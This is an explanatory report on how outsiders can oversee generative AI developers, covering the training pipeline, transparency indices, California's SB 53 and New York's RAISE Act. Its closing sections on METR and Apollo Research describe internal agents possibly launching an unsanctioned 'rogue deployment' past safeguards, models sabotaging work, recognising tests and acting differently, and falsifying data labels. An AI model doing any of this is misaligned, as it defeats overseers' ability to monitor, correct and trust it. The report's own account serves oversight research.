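# What outsiders need in order to oversee generative AI development

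## How generative models are built and what the three conditions mean

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video, sound or computer code in response to a request. Most run on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many uses. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable foundation models and largely decide what the public learns about them. Outside oversight means that someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, court, academic researcher or independent auditor, can check what the developer has made and act on the result. Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch (2023) argued in *Observe, inspect, modify* that such oversight depends on three conditions: outsiders must be able to observe how the industry builds and runs its models, inspect the models themselves, and change them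 or have them changed.

The people who must judge a model usually know far less about it than its developer does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most of the advanced models. They know least about systems that companies use only internally. Some developers are very open, and some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but the available information is patchy overall.

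Public buyers run into the problem when they ask a vendor simple questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public agencies about their AI products, reproduces one company's answer to a question about its training data. The company, which sells software that detects objects in cities, said its staff had curated "proprietary training datasets" from in-house and commercial sources, but a city cannot check any of these claims.

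Courts also struggle to obtain evidence about how these systems work. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a circular problem in which claimants need inside information to justify a request for evidence, but the company need not hand over that information until the request is justified. Its clearest example predates generative AI and involves TrueAllele, a program that estimates how well a DNA sample matches a suspect. Defendants in 24 American proceedings sought the program's source code, and in 21 of them the court declined to order disclosure. A New Jersey court did grant access, partly because reviewers with access to the code of a similar program, FST, had found that it left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation did not reveal this omission, which turned out to overstate the likelihood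 of guilt. Many possible programs can fit the same description of a method, and the harm may come from a detail of the one in use. The gap between description and system is at least as wide for AI models, since two nearly identical training procedures can produce different systems.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers draw on developers' expertise but make sure that others can check the developers' claims. The way developers build a model determines what a verifier would have to examine.

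### From raw data to released product

Development happens in stages that overlap in practice, and different firms sometimes carry out different stages. Each stage produces records, and at first the developer holds nearly all of them.

**Data collection.** Developers and the workers they hire gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. This stage produces the datasets, lists of sources and licences, the filtering code, and the proportions of each type of material. Outsiders rarely learn the most useful parts. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases and found that 37 adequately reported the amount of data, but only three adequately reported the mix of subject areas and only two the mix of languages. None met the study's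 standard for reporting overlap between training data and test questions, which can inflate a model's test scores. The 14 releases with reproducible data and published training code reported data processing better, but none adequately reported the mix of languages.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. When the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts these strengths. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but has not yet been trained to behave as an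 assistant. Besides the weights, this stage leaves training code, a configuration file that describes the network's structure, and records of the computing power used. Only two of the 41 releases in *What Carries Forward?* adequately reported the computing power used for the final training run. Some others gave a figure with too little explanation of how the developer had arrived at it.

**Checkpoints.** During training, developers save copies of the model's weights at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, allow engineers to restart after a failure and preserve the model as it was at that moment. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of language models built for research, illustrates what outsiders can do with a good collection. Its developers released 386 training states, generally one for every 40 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), along with the order in which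 the model received its data. Anyone with enough computing power can resume training from one of those states, measure the model's performance at that point, and regenerate the data behind any single step. If an unwanted behaviour appears between two checkpoints, a researcher can look at the training text from that interval. Even this collection is incomplete, because the developers saved more states than they released.

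**Fine-tuning.** Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further, usually with much less data and computing power, which changes the weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a dataset of examples of the kind of work it wants the model to do. In reinforcement learning, it rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. Human raters can judge the outputs, as can automatic checks in mathematics and programming. The example datasets, the raters' preferences and the reward rules record what the developer was trying to make the model do. Some fully open models, which come with their weights, training data and training code, make this sequence public. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from six stages, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides a separate repository for each stage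 after pre-training, so outsiders can compare the model before and after each one. Outsiders have nothing comparable for the leading commercial models.

**Testing.** Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specifications. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find failures. This produces test protocols, transcripts, scores, and results for earlier versions that fell short. Someone who receives only the final score cannot tell how thoroughly the testers searched for failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that red-teaming results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack. Models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Who did the testing matters too. The New Jersey court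 that granted access to TrueAllele noted that the program's own developer had written six of the seven validation studies.

Developers usually build a system around a model before anyone uses it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system may also have filters that block certain requests or answers. Anyone who tests the system is therefore testing the model and its filters together, and needs version and configuration records to know which combination produced a given answer.

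A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This use can leave logs of what staff and automated agents did with the model, and records of the safeguards in place. Outsiders may not know that any of this exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that whether a law applies to an internal system can depend on its capabilities, its uses and the computing power behind it, yet the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who governs their use.

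**Release.** A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model, or keep the weights and give customers access over the internet. Once the model is in use, new evidence accumulates, such as operating logs, complaints, incident reports and staff experience with the system. Much of it belongs to the organisations that use the model, and often nobody collects it, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns. Developers also keep changing the product, often through more fine-tuning. Cen and colleagues observe that by the time a dispute reaches a judge, the company may have updated or withdrawn the model that caused it.

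### AI systems as regulatory objects

With so many records in so many places, a regulator first has to decide what it is regulating. *Observe, inspect, modify*, an article by Ferrari and colleagues, addresses this question with the term "regulatory object", which comes from research on law and technology and means whatever a regulator understands itself to be regulating. Ferrari and colleagues argue that generative AI systems qualify because the systems are "material items", made of files, data, code and machines. Their test case is the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the article went online in November 2023. The article appeared in print in May 2025.

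In a 2025 book chapter, Ferrari explains the idea through older technologies. When Germany legislated on high-frequency trading, the authorities had to distinguish the trading algorithm from the trading platform and the trading firm before they could decide whether an algorithm was manipulative. To trace a genetically modified seed from farm to table, officials needed an agreed label and a standard detection method. "AI" is a looser term. It can refer to a chatbot, the model underneath or a whole industry, and an authority must define it before specifying what a company must open up or alter. Ferrari concedes that the comparison has limits. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's engines and other parts before it enters the market, and those parts are fixed. A generative model has a few kinds of component that can be arranged in countless ways, and its uses are just as varied.

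A diagram in the chapter divides generative AI into three levels, with consumer applications at the top, foundation models in the middle, and the computing infrastructure that everything runs on at the bottom. Ferrari borrows van Dijck's image of a tree, with the models as the trunk, to illustrate how a change to a model affects the levels above and below it. Within the model, the diagram marks the network architecture, the training datasets and the training procedures as things to observe. Public debate focuses on the datasets, mainly because of copyright and privacy, but Ferrari considers the architecture and training procedures equally important for oversight.

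### The three conditions

In the article, industrial observability covers the large-scale structure of the AI industry, including how consumer applications relate to the computing infrastructure they depend on. Ferrari's chapter calls the same condition "analytical" observability but still includes the economic setting. Public inspectability covers the technical details of the systems, especially the foundation models, down to individual files. Ferrari asks which components should be open to inspection, by whom and for what purpose, and describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open, so "public" does not have to mean publishing everything.

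Technical modifiability is how far someone can alter the models, for instance to add a digital watermark to their output. Ferrari does not treat this as good in itself. Who orders a change, and under what rules, matters as much as whether the change is possible. China, for example, forbids its citizens to remove the labels that mark AI-generated content, and Ferrari regards watermarking there as a form of censorship.

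Ferrari and colleagues hold that none of the three conditions is enough on its own. For a single company, observability is the degree to which outsiders can follow how it builds, uses and governs its models. Inspectability is the degree to which they can examine a model, its training data and its documentation. Modifiability is the degree to which someone other than the developer can change the model or have it changed.

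The chapter divides a foundation model into five layers and lists how outsiders could inspect each layer and who could modify it. The table below combines the two lists. Every row includes a model card, a standard document in which a developer describes a model.

| Layer | Format | Ways to inspect it | Who can modify it | Reasons to modify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data for the foundation model | Text, images, video or other media | Model card; the datasets | Developers, during pre-training | Less bias and harmful output; data protection law |
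| Specialised data for fine-tuning | Text, dialogue, labels | Model card; the fine-tuning dataset | Companies that deploy the model, during fine-tuning | Control over the behaviour added after pre-training; data protection law |
| Network architecture | Configuration file | Model card; the configuration file | Developers, during pre-training; users, if the model is trainable | Smaller size, shorter training, lower energy use; retraining on chosen data |
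| Trained model | Weights file | Model card; the weights file | Developers, during pre-training; users who train from scratch | None |
| Scripts for training and output | Computer code | Model card; the code | Developers, during pre-training; users who train from scratch | Control over replication, retraining and output |

Much of the table depends on timing. Once pre-training is over, a user who has the original dataset can study it but cannot remove anything from the finished model by editing the dataset. Ferrari therefore places changes to training data and architecture at the pre-training stage, when only the developer can make them. Others have the most room to act on fine-tuning data.

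The entry "none" for the trained model makes sense if it refers only to editing the weights by hand. Ferrari reasons that the weights are the end result of training, so changing them by hand would probably damage performance. But fine-tuning, the most common way to modify a finished model, also changes the weights, through more training. If the entry covered fine-tuning too, it would rule out what the second row recommends.

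The list also covers only the model and the materials that went into it, leaving out intermediate checkpoints, test results, internal use, and complaints after release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* includes nearly all of these, among them the system's intermediate states, in what a verifier should be able to see. A regulator that used the five layers as a checklist would get a thorough account of what the model is but learn rather little about what the company has done with it, which it would have to find out through observation.

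### Observing over time and receiving a disclosure

The preference for "observability" over the more familiar "transparency" grew out of earlier criticism of transparency. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, questioned the assumption that whoever can see a system also knows how it works and can govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, applied this criticism to online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. *Outside the Black Box* describes their proposal as a pragmatic alternative that combines criticism of transparency policy in general with criticism of the wish to open up algorithms.

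The usual case for transparency, as Rieder and Hofmann reconstruct it, is that disclosure makes an organisation visible, visibility gives insight, and insight leads to sound regulatory judgement. Any of these steps can fail. The organisation may arrange its disclosures to hide what matters. Even complete access may not give insight. In a spam filter that has learned from labelled emails, every word in a message contributes to the classification, so a reader of the program will not find one rule that explains why a message was marked as spam. The system may also have changed by the time the reader finishes examining it.

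Observation over time differs most from a one-off disclosure on this last problem. The company generally chooses what goes into a disclosure, and the reader learns only how things stood on the day it was made. Rieder and Hofmann criticise the "snapshot logic" of most proposals for audits for this reason. Continuous observation needs a channel that stays open, through which outsiders can ask their own questions and notice changes as they happen. In Germany, to take one of their examples, filling stations must report their petrol prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which makes them available online and through independent apps. These reports can show that two stations raised their prices within the same hour, which a yearly statement on pricing policy would not reveal.

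The channel also has to stay open when the company objects. Rieder and Hofmann point out that a platform can end voluntary access at any time, and until then controls which topics researchers may study and in how much detail. When researchers at New York University built a browser tool to study how advertisers targeted people on Facebook, the company sent them a cease-and-desist letter.

Their argument applies to generative AI with one adjustment. A platform's behaviour shifts as its users post and click, whereas a model checkpoint is a fixed file that a second examiner can check years later. Snapshots are therefore more useful for models than for platforms, if someone keeps them. What surrounds the model changes much more, including updates, filters, connected tools, uses inside the company and the company's own rules. A single disclosure about these goes out of date quickly, so continuous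 observation adds the most there.

### Catastrophic risk and democratic control

Ferrari and colleagues also have a political aim, which is to get people to see AI systems as "negotiable objects" rather than "mysterious forces" that endanger humanity's existence. Ferrari's chapter argues that talk of superintelligence and extinction makes AI look inevitable, when it is a product whose terms society can set. The chapter adds that companies often use this language to try to influence policymakers, including those who negotiated the AI Act.

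Later developments fit only part of this argument. Fear of catastrophe now motivates much of the outside evaluation of AI. Developers and governments base release decisions partly on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reports that laws in California and New York require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In these cases, worry about disaster has given officials a reason to demand evidence, which is close to treating the models as negotiable objects.

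A narrower version of this concern holds up better. If lawmakers give outsiders access because of catastrophic risk, the information outsiders get will mostly be about that risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* names several other subjects on which reporting is sparse and only developers can supply the facts, including the origin of training data, labour practices and environmental impact. A quarterly summary of catastrophic-risk assessments need not mention any of them.

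## Observing AI companies through what they publish

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from the companies' own model cards, technical reports, safety policies and announcements. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that this material is valuable but that policy should not rest on it alone. It cites tobacco companies, which for about fifty years hid data showing that their products were harmful. A developer may also avoid looking for problems in its own models, in which case it could publish everything it knows and the public would still not learn about those problems.

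How much outsiders can rely on a published claim depends on who else could tell if it were false, and that varies greatly by subject.

| What an outsider needs to know | Usual source | Can anyone outside check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Technical reports; cloud companies that rent out chips | Partly, by estimating from chips, buildings and electricity |
| Energy, water and emissions | Model cards; sustainability reports | Rarely; utilities and data-centre operators hold the meter readings |
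| Data labour (the people who write and rate training examples) | Company statements; workers' own accounts | Case by case, through workers, contractors and court papers |
| Suppliers and investors | Announcements; stock-exchange filings; the press | Often for listed companies, which publish audited accounts; much less for private ones |
| Models in use internally before release | The company | Hardly; California receives confidential summaries |
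| Safety practices | Published safety policies and test reports | Anyone can read the policy, but only someone with inside access can tell whether staff follow it |
| Incidents | Company notices; users; the press; lawsuits | Public failures, yes; internal ones only if someone reports them |

Suppliers matter partly because they may hold facts that the developer lacks. A company that trains its model on rented chips has to ask the cloud provider how much electricity the training used, and its contract may forbid it to publish the figure. Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, draw mainly on news reports, so they miss failures that never reached the press.

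### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other American universities have measured how much of this information companies make public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divides transparency into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Upstream indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Model indicators cover its properties, capabilities, risks and safeguards, and downstream indicators cover its distribution, usage rules and effects on society. A company gets one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy. The index scores each company on one flagship model, which in 2023 was GPT-4 for OpenAI and Llama 2 for Meta.

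For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched for public information, scored it and let the companies contest the results. All ten companies replied, and eight disputed specific scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same indicators, but its researchers asked companies to submit their own reports. In these reports, companies published previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

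Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) changed much more in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and writing 55 new ones on subjects such as synthetic training data and companies' commitments to governments. They also narrowed some questions. For example, they asked for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. Of the 23 companies they contacted, seven submitted reports. The researchers themselves compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and used an AI agent to search for material they might have missed.

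Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and the average score rose by nearly ten points at this stage.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 12 | 54 |
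| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the researchers | 41 | 14 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score of 2025. Companies did worst on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power and 29% on impact, which covers who uses the model and for what. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. The weak areas were similar in 2023, when companies scored lowest on impact (11%), labour and computing power (17% each), and data (20%).

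The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to attribute to declining openness alone, because the questions were harder and the group of companies was different. Participation also fell: 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted reports, against 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because the reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Part of the gap may arise because secretive companies are less likely to take part, but a company that writes its own report can also reveal facts that no search would find. The models changed too. Mistral's flagship, for example, was open-weight in 2024 and closed in 2025.

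Comparing only the nine companies that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions removes one of these problems. Seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Individual answers are the firmest evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs said its training dataset contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. When asked again in 2025, neither company gave this information.

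### Whether disclosure is worth measuring

A critic could object that the index measures what companies disclose, and that a disclosure may be false or useless. The objection is correct about false disclosures, because the scorers decide whether a statement is specific enough to earn a point but do not audit the company. For instance, IBM reported that building its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mainly weights) cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, but nobody can confirm these figures from the index.

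Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions awarded points for useless disclosures, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". For the 2025 edition, they instead asked developers which capabilities they had specifically trained for. Some weak answers predate this change. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs estimated that training its model had emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a range too wide to be useful. Under the 2025 rules, a company can now earn a point for energy use by saying that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does. Outsiders then know whom to ask, but still do not know how much energy the model used.

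Another weakness of the total score is that it weights every indicator equally. All 13 companies earned points for publishing terms of use and a change log, and each of those points counts as much as the one for disclosing how much water was used in training. IBM scored highest, but its model is small, and other companies' models matter more for safety. The companies whose models probably use the most computing power disclose the least about it.

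Still, some indicators measure whether outsiders can test a company's claims, which is the critic's concern. A company gets credit for a reproducible evaluation only if it publishes the code and prompts. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published test results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM made them reproducible. Only IBM made its risk results reproducible, and no company did so for safeguards.

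A low score is more informative than a high one, because anyone can look for a missing disclosure, while a high score may rest on statements that nobody has verified. Searches can still miss disclosures, as in 2025, when the AI agent found relevant material that the human team had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. The index is most useful as a list of what companies have not told the public, and its ranking of companies deserves less weight.

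### California's SB 53

The index depends on companies choosing to answer, but two American states now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It grew out of a failed bill, SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

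**Who must comply.** The Act covers "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or begun training a foundation model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the required contents, which include internal governance, the security of unreleased weights, plans for responding to incidents and independent assessments. The last item requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors, not to commission an audit. Before releasing a new frontier model or substantially changing an existing one, a developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add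 a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law firm ZwillGen describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes, or materially risks, death, serious injury or loss of control. However, late amendments limited some categories to events that actually cause harm, according to the Legislature's analysis. For example, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt. The office will therefore not learn of some near misses that could have warned it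 of more serious incidents.

**How the Act protects whistleblowers.** No frontier developer may use rules or contracts to stop a covered employee from disclosing information if that person reasonably believes the company endangers public health or safety or has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the concern. A "covered employee" is someone whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection shortly before passing the bill. An engineer in another department, or a contractor who rates training examples, must rely on California's general whistleblower law. This limit matters because staff may be the only people who can contradict a company's account of its internal models or safety practices.

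A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Developers send the confidential summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the California Legislature's digest of the Act, public-records law does not give citizens access to these summaries, to incident reports or to whistleblowers' reports.

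Under the Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Earlier drafts set the maximum at $10 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the current maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which partly addresses the concern that companies' disclosures may be untrue. A developer has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

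Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the Act with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the Act foundational but limited, and questioned whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The Act does produce statements that officials can compare with what happens later, but officials depend heavily on developers and their staff for the evidence to make that comparison.

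### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter law and then moved closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to file a report under it.

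New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it can cover companies based elsewhere. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and, as in California, send the state confidential summaries on internal use.

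New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* puts the deadline at 72 hours after a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that a critical safety incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as in California. These reports are also exempt from public-records requests. The Act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower section, so employees must rely on New York's general labour law.

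BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes a cap of $1 million per violation. The law is more distinctive in letting a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, write rules as well as enforce the law. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees towards the cost of supervision. If the rules leave gaps, the department can revise them without waiting for a new statute.

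### Federal attempts to override the states

Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws of this kind. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

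Members of Congress have drafted bills that would do the latter. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would also override state AI laws. In return, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

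Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the results could bring a federal standard. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January.

### Estimating what companies do not say

Both state laws depend on how much computing power a company uses to train a model, but in the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount used in their final training run. Outsiders who want to know whether a model passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations therefore usually have to estimate. Google told the researchers that exact figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods.

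Outsiders can estimate the computation used to train a model from a partial disclosure. Meta reported that pre-training its Llama 4 models took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the precision commonly used for training, an H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and in practice a training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. Multiplying this effective speed by the number of seconds in 7.38 million hours gives roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the legal threshold. The 40% is an assumption, but even if the chips had run constantly at full speed in a faster, less precise format, the total would have been about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, half the threshold. The estimate leaves out later training stages and failed experiments.

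The same disclosure allows a rough check on Meta's carbon figure. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so 7.38 million chip-hours implies about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. Meta reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes based on the local electricity supply, or roughly 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the American average. The figures are consistent but could still be inaccurate, because Meta worked from the chips' rated power and did not report a meter reading. Meta also reported zero tonnes under a different accounting method. Both totals can be correct, because the second method takes account of Meta's renewable energy purchases.

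Outsiders also can't tell from chip-hours how many chips a company used. Meta's total could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 100,000 running for three days. In 2024, Meta had told the index that it used 16,000 chips for an older model.

If a company gives no figures, outsiders can estimate its computing capacity from its buildings. Epoch AI, a research group, does this for large data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a site indicate how much power its computers can draw. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives roughly the number of chips the site can run. For example, a site with 100 megawatts for its computers could run about 70,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

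Each step in estimating a data center's computing power from satellite images adds uncertainty. Operators install spare cooling, and a finished building may be half empty. Newer chips do far more work per watt, so guessing the wrong generation can throw the estimate off by a factor of two or more, even if the electricity figure is right. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips are serving customers or training an unannounced model.

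## Observing AI companies from inside

Only someone with access to a company's records can tell which models its chips are training. Embedded evaluators have some of that access. They work for an outside organisation but spend weeks or months inside an AI company, using its internal systems.

Earlier outside testers saw much less. They typically received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Some had less than a week, a few had more than 20 working days, and others got no access before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside tests as a way to confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. An embedded evaluator can also ask what evidence the company has for its claims and look at records that the company's reports leave out.

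### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, piloted deeper access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. It looked at AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

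Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it can reveal intentions that are concealed in the answer. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly the technology was progressing.

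A customer can test a released model for dangerous skills, but cannot find out what a company's own agents have permission to do or whether anyone reads their logs. METR needed such facts to assess which harmful actions agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards (opportunity). METR concluded that in February and March 2026, internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one that could withstand strong countermeasures, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

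METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. This gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

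The pilot assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is launching a product. This partly answers Rieder and Hofmann's criticism of audits that capture a single moment. But the assessment covered only four weeks, and METR's plan to repeat it in late 2026 was tentative.

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The most serious weakness was that any company could withdraw silently before it had approved the release of its unpublished information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. Even if no company left, METR and the companies knew that any of them could.

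Companies could also redact or anonymise their unpublished information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A regulator would probably want those comparisons most, because it would need to know which company had the weakest monitoring.

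A commenter on METR's summary concluded that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its findings but agrees that future assessments need clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

METR has also publicly disagreed with a company. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An outsider with access can thus influence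 what a company writes about its risks.

Access of this kind still involves a lot of trust. Reviewers of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, had to assume for many claims that Anthropic was answering in good faith. They warned that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. An evaluator who can look up the records has less need to assume good faith.

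### What tests of a finished model miss

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks that outside testing must begin well before release. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. Finally, models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

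Apollo Research's test of OpenAI's Astra model illustrates the last problem. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. The low rate could mean that Astra was more honest, or that it behaved well because it suspected a test. Apollo concluded that the result was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

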